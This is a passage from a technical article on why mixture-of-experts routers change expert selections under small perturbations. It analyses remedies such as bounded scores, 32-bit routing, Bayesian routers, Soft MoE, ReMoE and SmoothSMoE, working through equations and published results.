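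Rescaling does not help with rounding errors in the scores either. Dividing 129.4 and 128.6 by 128 gives 1.011 and 1.005, which still round to the same number in bfloat16, because the format keeps the same number of significant digits at every scale. Subtracting 128 from both scores helps because the results, 1.4 and 0.6, round to different numbers.

The z-loss can encourage such a subtraction. Its gradient for one score is

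$$\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial s_{t,i}} = \frac{2}{T}\,p_{t,i}\,\ln\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ is the softmax probability of expert $i$. When the logarithm is positive, training pushes down all the scores, and the likeliest experts' scores most. But the penalty vanishes once the logarithm is zero, and the router can reach that point without changing any gap between scores. In the example, subtracting 2.56 from all four scores brings the penalty to zero and leaves the margin, the selection and the softmax weights as they were. A linear router can make this shift only approximately, because the right amount varies from token to token.

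The z-loss can therefore reduce swaps caused by rounding when large scores share a common offset. There is no similar reason to expect it to reduce swaps caused by a change in the hidden state. Yang and colleagues trained their linear router with the z-loss, and the router still changed experts for up to about 14% of tokens in their noise test.

### Scoring by direction

A linear score combines two lengths and an angle:

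$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos\theta_i$$

An expert whose row $w_i$ is long can win tokens that point in a rather different direction. X-MoE, a router that Chi, Dong and colleagues proposed in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022), removes both lengths. It first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, $q$. It then compares $q$ with a learned vector $k_i$ for each expert:

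$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert} = \cos\theta_i$$

Chi and colleagues wanted to stop training from making hidden states less varied by pulling them towards the experts' vectors. Their router's scores always lie between −1 and 1, but dividing them by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax still allows one expert to get much more weight than another.

Scoring by direction is sensitive to small changes in $q$ when $q$ is short. Adding a vector of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 10 by at most 0.6 degrees, but it can turn a vector of length 0.2 by 30 degrees. A router that uses plain dot products without added constants has the same weakness. Doubling $q$ doubles all its scores and leaves their order unchanged, so its selection also depends only on the direction of $q$.

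### Bounded scores

L2R, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps some influence for the lengths but restricts it. With their settings for language models, the score is

$$s_i = \big(1 + \tanh\lVert q\rVert\big)\Big(1 + \frac{\lVert k_i\rVert - 1}{4}\Big)\cos\theta_i$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the first factor stays between 1 and 2 however long $q$ is. The second factor reduces the advantage of long expert vectors. A vector of length 3 gets 1.5 times the score of a vector of length 1, instead of three times. The second factor has no upper limit, so the scores are bounded only if training keeps the experts' vectors from growing indefinitely.

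Yang and colleagues present this as control over how fast a score can change with the input. Writing $\phi$ for the first factor and $\psi$ for the second, they prove that the rate of change is at most

$$\psi\left(|\phi'| + \frac{\phi}{\lVert q\rVert}\right)$$

The last term grows without limit as $q$ gets shorter, so the guarantee requires a minimum length for $q$. Bounded scoring does not remove the weakness for short vectors.

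The first factor is also the same for every expert, so it cannot change their order. For fixed weights, bounded scores rank the experts differently from dot products only because they compress the lengths of the experts' vectors. Any further effect on the selection must come from training, which may produce different weights when the scores have a different shape.

L2R also shortens $q$, to only two numbers in the main experiments, and can give each expert several vectors. The expert's score is then the logarithm of the sum of $e^{s}$ over its vectors, so the expert can serve tokens that point in several unrelated directions.

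### What the noise test of L2R found

Yang and colleagues ran their noise test on five routers, with eight of 64 experts active. The fourth column below shows the share of tokens affected, calculated from the overlap by assuming that one expert changed for each affected token.

| Router | Same top expert | Overlap of all eight | Tokens that changed an expert | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
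| Linear | 0.974 | 0.968 | 14% | 39.6 |
| Linear with bounded scores | 0.985 | 0.981 | 9% | 41.6 |
| X-MoE | 0.957 | 0.968 | 14% | 41.5 |
| Two-number $q$ with dot products | 0.673 | 0.831 | 76% | 40.3 |
| Two-number $q$ with bounded scores | 0.985 | 0.992 | 4% | 41.2 |

Bounded scoring made both the linear router and the two-number router steadier. In the linear router, it cut the share of tokens that changed their top expert from 2.6% to 1.5%. Shrinking $q$ to two numbers without bounding the scores was harmful. One likely reason is that 64 vectors spread evenly around a circle are less than six degrees apart, so neighbouring experts score almost the same.

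Crowding alone cannot explain the result, because the steadiest router used the same two-dimensional space. Its highest score exceeded the second-highest by 0.18 on average. Evenly spaced expert vectors of length 1 could produce a gap of at most 0.01, so training must have given the experts uneven directions or lengths. The figures do not show which of these made the selection steadier.

The most accurate version of L2R used 16 vectors per expert and had a benchmark average of 43.3, but the noise test covered only the version with one vector per expert. The average also overstates the improvement in quality. MMLU makes up half of it, and guessing scores 25% on that test because each question has four options. The linear router scored 22.7% on MMLU and the best version of L2R scored 27.6%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the average. On the other four tests, the linear router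 averaged 57%. With bounded scores alone it averaged 59%, the same as the best version of L2R.

The results on images were clearer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a model with 16 experts in each of its last four blocks classified 74.1% of images correctly with a linear router and 76.6% with L2R. Four vectors per expert worked best here. With 16, the best number for language, accuracy was 75.2%.

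L2R with 16 vectors per expert needs about 6% as many router parameters as a linear router, but the model took longer to generate a token, 47.1 milliseconds instead of 43.8. This is because the chip handles one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than several small operations.

### Computing the router in 32-bit precision

A more direct remedy for rounding is to give the scores more digits. Motif Technologies trained Motif 3's experts largely in an 8-bit format but kept the router scores and selection biases in the 32-bit format float32. Float32 has 24 significant binary digits and bfloat16 has eight, so float32's rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller.

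The extra digits matter especially for a router with a selection bias. Motif 3 adjusts its biases in steps of 0.001, but bfloat16 values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If an expert's sigmoid value is 0.600 and its bias rises from 0 to 0.001, bfloat16 rounds both totals to the same number. The load could then stay uneven for several updates and change abruptly when the total rounds to a new number.

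Using 32-bit arithmetic in the router adds little overhead because the router is small. In Motif 3, it has roughly 1% as many weights as the nine experts that process each token. But 32-bit arithmetic in the router cannot restore digits that earlier layers have lost. If two programs round differently in attention or in the experts, their routers receive different hidden states and may still select different experts.

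Motif Technologies reports no comparison between 32-bit and lower-precision routing. The best evidence for 32-bit routing is still the experiment by Fedus and colleagues, in which using float32 only in the router kept a model from diverging. That result does not show how many expert selections the extra precision changed.

### Adding noise on purpose

Motif Technologies also added random noise to the router scores early in training. For expert $i$ at training step $t$,

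$$\tilde s_i = s_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma_t$ falls from $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ to $\sigma_{\min}$ along half a cosine wave over $T_{\text{noise}}$ steps:

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\sigma_{\text{start}} - \sigma_{\min})\left[1 + \cos\!\left(\pi \min\!\left(\tfrac{t}{T_{\text{noise}}}, 1\right)\right)\right]$$

The noise lets experts that narrowly missed the selection process some tokens, so the router can learn whether they are useful. If two experts' scores differ by $\gamma$, the noise reverses their order with probability

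$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_t}\right)$$

When two experts' scores differ by 0.1, the chance that noise reverses their order is 47% at a noise level of 1, 24% at 0.1 and practically zero at 0.01. As the noise is reduced, the router therefore goes from selecting many different experts to selecting only its usual choice and those with nearly equal scores.

Motif Technologies reports that, in a controlled comparison on models with about 10 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load fell towards the typical load much sooner with noise in the router's scores than without it. Training loss also fell faster at first. These benefits came mostly at the start of training, so the comparison is evidence that noise helps balance the load early, but it does not establish that the finished router is less sensitive to changes in its input.

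Deliberate noise also makes routing fluctuate, since the same token can go to different experts from one step to the next. A developer can choose the size of this noise and switch it off before deployment, but rounding errors and changes in wording remain. Deliberate noise moves each expert's score independently, whereas a change in the hidden state moves the scores of experts with similar rows in the router's weight matrix together. A router trained under one kind of noise may therefore be poorly prepared for the other.

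### Routers that treat their own scores as uncertain

An ordinary router computes a single score for each expert, with no measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian router instead uses a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about which experts suit a token. Li's thesis compares six Bayesian routers, which introduce this uncertainty at three different points.

Three methods treat the router's weights as uncertain. One randomly sets 5% of the hidden state's numbers to zero, repeats this 35 times and averages the resulting softmax probabilities. Another trains ten separate routers and averages their probabilities. The third, called SWAG, continues training at a high learning rate, records how the weights change, fits a normal distribution to them and draws 35 sets of weights from it. All three then select the $k$ experts with the highest average probabilities.

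Two more routers treat the scores as uncertain, an approach called variational routing. A small additional network reads the hidden state $x$ and predicts a correction $\Delta(x)$ to the ordinary scores and a matrix $L(x)$ that describes their uncertainty. The router draws $M$ sets of scores and averages their softmax probabilities:

$$s^{(m)} = s + \Delta(x) + L(x)\,\epsilon^{(m)}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\big(s^{(m)}\big), \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(\bar p, k)$$

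Here $\epsilon^{(m)}$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. In the simpler version, each expert's score has its own independent uncertainty. In the fuller version, the scores of related experts can rise and fall together. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a multiple of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - N - \ln|\Sigma|\Big), \qquad \Sigma = LL^{\top}$$

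where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $|\Sigma|$ the determinant. This term is smallest when the correction is zero and every score has an independent uncertainty of 1. It keeps the router close to the pre-trained one and prevents the uncertainty from shrinking to nothing.

The last router treats the selection as uncertain and needs no averaging. A small network predicts a temperature for each token, and the router draws $k$ experts at random from the softmax of the scores divided by that temperature. A higher temperature makes the draw more random.

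Li applied the methods to Granite's ten most fragile layers and repeated the noise test:

| Router | What it treats as uncertain | Overlap | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.650 | – |
| Random draw, fixed temperature | Selection | 0.722 | – |
| Random zeros in the hidden state | Weights | 0.822 | 2.3% |
| Ten routers | Weights | 0.824 | 0.7% |
| Random draw, learned temperature | Selection | 0.840 | 0.7% |
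| Variational, independent scores | Scores | 0.853 | 0.8% |
| SWAG | Weights | 0.883 | 2.3% |
| Variational, correlated scores | Scores | 0.897 | 1.1% |

The number of experts replaced, out of eight, fell from about 1.7 to 0.5 with SWAG and to 0.4 with the best variational router. But part of this gain may come from extra training rather than from modelling uncertainty, because Li started each Bayesian router from the trained ordinary router and trained it further. Training the ordinary router for the same number of additional steps would show how much.

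The most successful version also needs a much larger additional network as the number of experts grows. For $N$ experts, this network has to predict $N(N+1)/2$ numbers to describe how the scores vary together, which is 820 for Granite's 40 experts but 73,920 for the 384 experts in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the additional network's inner width were a quarter of the model's, as in Granite, the weights that produce these numbers would total about 132 million per layer, twice as many as in one expert.

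### Steadier routing and better calibration

Li and Wicker extended the work in 2026 to versions of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE. They were interested mainly in calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On science questions from OpenBookQA, the variational router with correlated scores reduced it sharply while accuracy stayed nearly the same:

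| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, variational | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.252 | 0.015 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.127 | 0.014 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.168 | 0.054 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in stability was much smaller on Qwen than on Granite. The variational router raised Qwen's overlap from 0.614 to 0.672 (9%) at a noise level of 0.005, and from 0.532 to 0.612 (15%) at 0.010. Li and Wicker's headline improvement of 38% matches Granite's rise from 0.650 to 0.897.

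Randomness can reduce overconfidence by itself, so better calibration does not show that the choice of experts was steadier. Drawing experts at random with a fixed temperature cut Granite's calibration error from 0.252 to 0.107, although accuracy fell to 71.6%. Calibration and overlap also did not always improve together. SWAG had a higher overlap than the router that randomly zeroes parts of the hidden state (0.883 against 0.822), but a slightly higher calibration error (0.041 against 0.037).

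### Does averaging steady the choice or only the measurement?

Averaging over random errors sounds as if it should make a selection more reliable. If the errors affect all experts alike, however, it changes nothing. Suppose expert $i$ scores higher than expert $j$, and let $A = e^{s_i}$ and $B = e^{s_j}$. Random errors multiply these by $u$ and $v$, and an equally likely draw has the two errors exchanged. With $R$ for the other experts' total, the difference between the two experts' probabilities, added up over both draws, is

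$$\frac{Au - Bv}{Au + Bv + R} + \frac{Av - Bu}{Av + Bu + R} = \frac{(A-B)\big[2(A+B)uv + R(u+v)\big]}{(Au+Bv+R)(Av+Bu+R)}$$

This is positive whenever $A > B$, so expert $i$ keeps the higher average probability. With enough samples, the router selects the same experts it would select without noise.

A Bayesian router can improve on the ordinary one only if training changes the scores or makes some experts' scores more uncertain than others. Unequal uncertainty changes the experts' order because the exponential function curves upward, so averaging favours experts with uncertain scores. If B's score is exactly 1.0 and C's is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of $e^{s}$ is $e^{1.4}$ for C and $e^{1.0}$ for B. When the probability is spread over many other experts, C overtakes B. Either change can move the boundaries between selections away from common hidden states, which would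 make selection more stable, but the layer's output still jumps when a token crosses a boundary.

Using a limited number of samples also adds randomness. Suppose the average probabilities of two experts differ by 0.002, and the difference varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the router averages 35 draws, it ranks the two experts in the wrong order about 41% of the time, so two runs on the same hidden state would rank them differently almost half the time.

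The measured overlap depends on whether the two runs use the same random numbers. A router that ignores its input and picks eight of 40 experts at random has a perfect overlap of 1 if both runs use the same random numbers, but about 0.12 if each run uses fresh ones. If the program draws new numbers each time, only the second figure describes what a user would experience.

This casts doubt on the results for the two routers that draw experts at random. Fresh draws in each run should normally lower the overlap, but the router with a fixed temperature raised it from 0.650 to 0.722. Li also found that the other router's learned temperature often fell towards zero during training, which turns random drawing into ordinary top-k selection, yet its overlap still reached 0.840. Shared random numbers or the additional training could explain these gains, but random selection alone could not. Running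 each router twice on the same hidden state, with fresh random numbers and no added noise, would show how much disagreement the sampling causes.

The methods that average have a different limitation because they average the probabilities before selecting the top $k$. Li and Wicker point out that selecting the top $k$ separately for each sample and then averaging the results would give a different answer. In the example with experts A, B, C and D, about half the samples might select A and B, and the rest A and C. A slight change in the input might then move the split from 51–49 to 49–51, which would hardly change the average output. Selecting first would make the layer's output steadier as well as its scores, but the model would have to run three experts instead of two. With many samples and many nearly tied experts, it might have to run far more, which is why Li and Wicker chose to average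 first.

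## Making the switch between experts gradual

With bounded or averaged scores, the layer's output still jumps at each boundary where the router swaps one expert for another, because both experts have gate weights well above zero there. The jump would disappear if the outgoing expert's weight fell to zero before the router dropped it and the incoming expert's weight started from zero. The output would then be a continuous function of the hidden state.

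### Mixing the tokens

Soft MoE makes no selection at all. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, designed it for images, where each token is a small patch of the picture. An expert receives a weighted average of all the patches instead of individual ones. With one learned vector $\phi_j$ per expert, the input to expert $j$ is

$$u_j = \sum_t D_{tj}\,x_t, \qquad D_{tj} = \frac{e^{\phi_j \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\phi_j \cdot x_{t'}}}$$

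Each patch then gets a weighted average of all the experts' outputs:

$$h_t = \sum_j C_{tj}\,E_j(u_j), \qquad C_{tj} = \frac{e^{\phi_j \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\phi_{j'} \cdot x_t}}$$

Every weight is positive and changes smoothly, so there is no cut-off at which an expert switches on or off. With 256 patches and 256 experts, each expert runs once, so the experts together use about as much computation as a dense layer processing the same patches.

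One Soft MoE model reached 89.2% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% for a dense model that took almost twice as long per image. The Soft MoE model had 13.1 billion parameters and the dense model had 0.67 billion. Much of the benefit came from the extra parameters rather than the routing. In a smaller test with ten labelled examples per class, a dense model scored 62.3% and Soft MoE scored 74.8%. A version with no router, which gave each patch position its own expert, scored 69.1% and so achieved more than half of the gain.

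### Merging the experts' weights

SMEAR, the method of Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, averages the experts themselves. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for its softmax probability, the layer builds one merged expert and runs only that:

$$h = E\Big(x;\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\theta_i\Big)$$

Averaging the experts' weights differs from averaging their outputs because each expert applies a nonlinear function. Merging adds little computation only if many tokens share the merged expert. Adding one expert's weights to the average takes about half as much computation as processing one token with that expert. With eight experts and a text of 128 tokens, a single merge adds about 3% to the computation needed to run one expert. Merging separately for each token would require five times as much computation as running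 one expert, not far below the eight times needed to run every expert. SMEAR therefore makes one routing decision for the whole text.

Muqeeth and colleagues tested SMEAR by adding small experts to a frozen language model, T5, and training them on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. SMEAR scored 2.7% higher than a version with experts assigned by task, and about the same as running all the experts and averaging their outputs. In a similar test on images, it scored 1.5% higher than Soft MoE. The researchers did not train a large model from scratch.

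### Why text generation is difficult for both

Soft MoE gives each expert an average over all the tokens as input, so in a language model it would leak information from later tokens to earlier ones, as expert-choice routing does.

Restricting each average to earlier tokens would stop the leak. Puigcerver and colleagues mention this option but warn that it could tie experts to particular positions in the text, and they leave it to future work. The restriction would also remove the savings in computation, because each new token changes every expert's average, so all the experts would have to run for every token.

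SMEAR has the same leak if its router uses the whole text. Muqeeth and colleagues avoided this because T5 has one part that processes the input and another that generates the answer. The routers in the second part used only the complete input. Most current language models don't have these separate parts.

A later method, Lory, merges experts once per segment of text and preserves token order. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE: Fully Differentiable Mixture-of-Experts with ReLU Routing*, tested it with segments of 256 tokens. Lory averaged 37.7 on their benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for top-k routing and 38.2 for a dense model.

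### Gates that close at zero

Wang, Zhu and Chen's own method keeps a separate choice for each token but replaces the top-k rule. (It is unrelated to the method for reusing experts, also called ReMoE, by Zhu and colleagues.) The gate weight is the router score itself if the score is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$g_i = \max(0, s_i), \qquad h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. If an expert's score falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the layer loses only 1% of that expert's output. Experts no longer compete for a fixed number of places, so stability depends on how fast each score changes, not on the routing margin.

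Nothing in this formula limits how many experts run, and a model usually does better with more of them. Training therefore adds a penalty on the gate weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,g_{t,i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the expert's load relative to its fair share, so the penalty weighs more heavily on busy experts and also serves as a balancing loss. After each step, the program multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.2 if too many experts were active and divides it by 1.2 if too few were. This keeps the average number of active experts per token at $k$, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. Rare tokens got more experts than common ones such as "the".

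The description "fully differentiable" needs some qualification. The gate weight has a kink at zero, and a gate that is closed for a token gets no gradient from that token, just like an unselected expert in top-k routing. An expert whose gate is closed for every token therefore has the same difficulty recovering as one that top-k routing never selects.

Because $\lambda$ starts at only $10^{-8}$, most experts are active at the beginning of training. Each step in this phase takes nearly as much compute as a step of training a dense model, which Tran Huu and colleagues criticize, but the phase lasted only about 100 of 60,000 steps in Wang, Zhu and Chen's main experiments. In a longer run on 120 billion tokens, training took 120.5 hours instead of 119.7.

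The busy start does explain part of the gain in quality. To check this, Wang, Zhu and Chen trained ordinary top-1 models that used six experts per token for the first 100 steps when there were eight experts in total, and a similar warm-up for larger numbers. The table gives the prediction loss on held-out text for models with 182 million active parameters:

| Experts per layer | Top-1 | Top-1 with warm-up | ReMoE |
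|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.936 | 1.928 | 1.921 |
| 32 | 1.874 | 1.869 | 1.852 |
| 128 | 1.852 | 1.841 | 1.815 |

The warm-up accounts for about half of the improvement with eight experts, and for a quarter to a third with more experts. With 128 experts, ReMoE's perplexity is still about 2.6% lower than that of the top-1 model with warm-up.

ReMoE's expert selection also fluctuated less during training. After each update, the researchers ran a fixed set of tokens and counted how many experts had switched on or off. With 16 or 32 experts, the rate was two to three times higher for top-k routing. The count favours ReMoE, possibly by up to a factor of two, because a top-k swap always switches one expert on and another off, while a ReLU gate can change alone. But the count doesn't reflect ReMoE's main advantage, that an expert has almost no weight when it switches.

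Treating the experts as a continuum does not by itself remove the jumps. *∞-MoE* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbered experts with a continuous index, which is drawn at random for each token and determines which parts of one large feed-forward network are active. The network still keeps only a top fraction of its units, and a unit generally has a weight above zero when it drops out, so the output can still jump. The paper's test of "routing stability" measures load balance, or how evenly the model uses the units.

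### Smoothing only near the cut-off

SmoothSMoE, the method of Tran Huu and colleagues, keeps top-k routing and changes it only near a tie. This follows from their geometric result that most inputs close to a boundary are close to a tie of just two experts. Below the $k$-th highest score lies a strip of width $\varepsilon$, and experts in the strip run with reduced weight:

1. Compute the router scores and find the $k$-th highest, $s_{(k)}$.
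2. Keep the top $k$ experts with their scores unchanged.
3. For every other expert, compute its position in the strip, $u = (s_i - s_{(k)} + \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. This is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top.
4. Drop the expert if $u \le 0$. Otherwise add $\ln q(u)$ to its score.
5. Apply softmax to the scores of all the remaining experts and add up their weighted outputs.

The function in step 4 is

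$$q(u) = \frac{u^a}{u^a + (1-u)^b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Its logarithm is what the paper calls the log-smoothstep. Since $e^{s + \ln q} = q\,e^{s}$, adding $\ln q$ to a score multiplies the expert's weight by $q$ before the softmax rescales the weights.

In an example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $a = b = 1$ and $k = 2$, experts A, B and C score 2.00, 1.00 and 0.95. C is halfway up the strip, so $u = 0.5$ and $q = 0.5$, which halves its unnormalised weight from 2.59 to 1.29. The gate weights are then 0.65 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.11 for C. Ordinary top-2 routing would give 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

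If C's score rises to 1.00, $q$ reaches 1 and B and C have equal weights. When C overtakes B, B becomes the expert in the strip and its weight falls gradually to zero as its score drops further behind, so no weight jumps at any point.

The same idea should work with a selection bias. The program would compute $u$ from the biased scores and multiply the unbiased gate weights by $q$. Both experts would then run on both sides of a tie, so the difference between their unbiased scores would no longer cause a jump.

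### Setting the width of the strip

A fixed $\varepsilon$ would be hard to choose, because the scale of the scores differs between routers and changes during training. If all the scores doubled, a strip of the same width would contain fewer experts. Training therefore adjusts $\varepsilon$ with a boundary loss:

$$L_{\text{boundary}} = \alpha\,\varepsilon\,(K - k^*)$$

$K$ is the average number of active experts, $k^*$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If too many experts are active, reducing $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss, so the strip narrows; it widens if too few are active. Tran Huu and colleagues normally set $k^* = k + 0.5$. In a six-layer model, $\varepsilon$ started close to zero, grew rapidly after learning-rate warmup, and then settled with about 2.5 experts active in each layer.

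An average of half an additional expert per token is a lot for a method meant to act only near ties. If no token got more than one, half of all tokens would have one. According to the theory, additional experts are rare when the strip is thin enough, but this target makes the strip wide enough for them to be common.

### Results on text and images

The most direct test of continuity used the image network in which Tran Huu and colleagues had found the jumps. They copied its weights into a smoothed version and moved the input across the same boundaries. The change in output now shrank to zero as the steps got shorter, which confirmed the continuity expected from the mathematics.

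Most of the other experiments measure the quality of the model. For language modelling, the researchers trained a small six-layer network with 16 experts per layer on WikiText-103. They also tested it on a version of the text in which the word "AAA" replaced 2.5% of the words at random. The figures are test perplexities, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Router | Experts active when used | Original text | Altered text |
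|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 2 | 35.52 ± 0.13 | 44.18 ± 0.12 |
| ReMoE | 2 on average | 35.35 ± 0.12 | 44.00 ± 0.45 |
| SmoothSMoE | 2.5 on average | 34.35 ± 0.22 | 42.85 ± 0.29 |
| SmoothSMoE, annealed | 2 | 34.62 ± 0.04 | 43.18 ± 0.19 |

SmoothSMoE lowered perplexity by about 3%, much more than the variation between runs. It also predicted the altered text better, but it started from a lower perplexity, and changing the words raised perplexity by 24% to 25% for every router. The test therefore gives no evidence that smooth routing makes a model more robust to changed words.

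ReMoE may have been at a disadvantage here because Tran Huu and colleagues trained it densely for the first two of 80 epochs, or 2.5% of training, compared with about 0.17% in the original experiments. Its small gain over top-2 routing is therefore weak evidence of how the two continuous methods compare when each is well tuned.

On EnWiki-8, which tests prediction one character at a time, SmoothSMoE needed 1.122 bits per character and the ordinary router 1.153.

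The gains on other tasks were smaller. The researchers replaced one layer of the language model BERT-large with a mixture-of-experts layer and tested the model on five GLUE tasks. With two active experts, the average score was 81.17 for the ordinary router, 81.18 for ReMoE and 81.65 for SmoothSMoE. On most of the tasks, the difference was within the variation between runs. On RTE, for example, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 73.28 ± 1.02 and 73.40 ± 0.85.

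On DomainBed, which tests image classifiers on kinds of pictures absent from their training data, smoothing raised average accuracy from 66.84% to 67.4%. About two thirds of the gain came from one of the five datasets, which consists of wildlife camera photographs. Four of the five baseline figures came from an earlier publication, so the smoothed and ordinary routers were not run side by side on those four datasets. Soft MoE scored 65.66%, below the ordinary router, despite its strong results on larger image collections.

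The largest model, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, had 5.6 billion parameters and four experts per layer. Its average score over ten benchmarks rose from 54.53 to 55.07. Seven scores went up and three went down, and one visual perception benchmark accounted for more than half of the total gain. There are no repeated runs to show how much these scores vary by chance.

### How much of the gain comes from additional experts?

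With $k = 2$, the smoothed model uses 2.5 experts per token instead of 2, which is 25% more expert computation. Using more experts per token usually improves a model, so a lower perplexity does not prove that smoothness helps.

Tran Huu and colleagues tested this with more active experts. On WikiText-103, test perplexity was 33.88 ± 0.17 for top-4 routing, 33.41 ± 0.09 for top-5 and 33.30 ± 0.07 for smoothed routing with 4.5 experts. Interpolating between top-4 and top-5 gives about 33.65 for an ordinary router with 4.5 experts. By this estimate, the additional half expert would explain roughly 40% of the smoothed model's gain over top-4, and something else must explain the rest. The smoothed model's lead over top-5 is within the variation between runs, but it used fewer experts.

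SmoothSMoE was not compared with top-3 routing at the setting used in the main experiments, where an extra half expert is a larger share of the total. Going from two experts to four lowered perplexity by 1.64 points, so if each expert helped equally, an extra half expert would account for about 0.4 points of SmoothSMoE's 1.17-point improvement. The true figure is probably higher, because the first additional expert normally helps most.

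The annealed version avoids the extra computation when the model is in use. Training kept the target at 2.5 experts for 40 epochs, reduced it steadily to 2 over the next 20, and held it there for the last 20. The finished model ran with an ordinary top-2 router. On the test text, it kept 0.90 points of the 1.17-point improvement in perplexity, or about three quarters. On the validation text, which was set aside for checks during development, it kept 58%. In the vision-language model, the annealed version averaged 54.98, almost as high as the fully smoothed one.

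This is good evidence that smoothing during training can produce a better top-2 model, but it doesn't show that the smoothness caused the improvement, because the annealed model also used more experts. Over the 80 epochs, it used about 2.3 per token, 16% more than the baseline. Wang, Zhu and Chen's warm-up experiment suggests that using more experts early in training can help even when the router selects them by ordinary top-k. A fair control would activate a third expert for half of the tokens on the same schedule, without smoothing.

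The jumps also return in the annealed model, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the target falls to 2 and the switch between experts becomes abrupt again. This version's better perplexity is therefore not progress towards stable outputs in the finished model.

### Continuous but steep

Continuity guarantees that a small enough change in the input changes the output very little, but the input change may have to be extremely small. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a millionth of a unit is continuous, but for almost any practical purpose it behaves like a step.

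This matters for SmoothSMoE because its experiments did not use the gentle setting $a = b = 1$. They used $a = 1$ and $b = 50$, which gives a much steeper curve:

| Position in the strip, $u$ | Gap below the $k$-th score if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Multiplier for $a = b = 1$ | Multiplier for $a = 1$, $b = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
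| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the steep setting, an expert reaches 95% of its full weight within the lowest tenth of the strip. Candidate C in the earlier example is halfway up, so it would keep nearly all its weight instead of half. The rule comes close to running every expert that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the $k$-th, with a short ramp at the edge. The method moves the sensitive region from the tie to $\varepsilon$ below it.

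Suppose A and B still score 2.00 and 1.00, and C rises from 0.90 to 0.91. With the steep curve, C's gate weight goes from 0 to 0.19. With the gentle curve, it would reach only 0.02. An ordinary top-2 swap between B and C would shift a weight of 0.27 from one to the other. The steep curve therefore removes less than a third of the jump in weight for a 0.01 change in score.

Smoothing does much better for very small changes. Where the multiplier is steepest, a shift of 0.0001 in C's score changes it by about 0.02, whereas a hard cut-off could replace the expert completely. Smoothing should therefore be more useful against rounding errors than against a reworded sentence, which may move the scores much further. The benefit depends on the values of $\varepsilon$ that the model learns.

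Other continuous routers can become steep. Puigcerver and colleagues found that Soft MoE's softmax weights approached all-or-nothing choices as the hidden dimension grew, which made training unstable. They fixed this by scaling the vectors to a length of 1 and learning a single scale factor for the scores. A ReLU gate has a slope of 1 for positive scores, but the score changes quickly with the hidden state if the router's weight vector for that expert has a large norm.

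For all these methods, comparing the layer's outputs over a range of noise levels is more informative than counting how many selected experts stay the same. A gentle router's output would change roughly in proportion to the noise. A steep router's output would barely change at first, then change sharply at about the noise level where scores begin to cross the ramp.

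## Making similar tokens choose the same experts

Smooth routers make the switch between experts more gradual, but they still score each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues attribute routing fluctuation to this. In their statistical model of the layer, a token's probabilities over the experts depend only on its own hidden state. Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state can therefore go to different experts if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the router has no mechanism for keeping them together.

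Choosing experts independently for each token is only part of the cause, because tokens change experts only if their margins are small. Averaging scores over similar tokens doesn't cancel the effect of a weight update either. If an update changes an expert's row by $\delta$, the score of a hidden state $x$ changes by $\delta \cdot x$, which is almost the same for similar tokens. Averaging can still widen a nearly tied token's margin if the scores of similar tokens differ more clearly between experts.

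### Averaging over similar tokens

Nguyen and colleagues' similarity-aware routing works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary softmax probabilities $p_{u,i}$ of every expert $i$ for every token $u$ in the text.
2. Compare the hidden state of token $t$ with that of every token $u$, and turn the results into weights $m_{tu}$ that add up to 1.
3. Average the probabilities with these weights.
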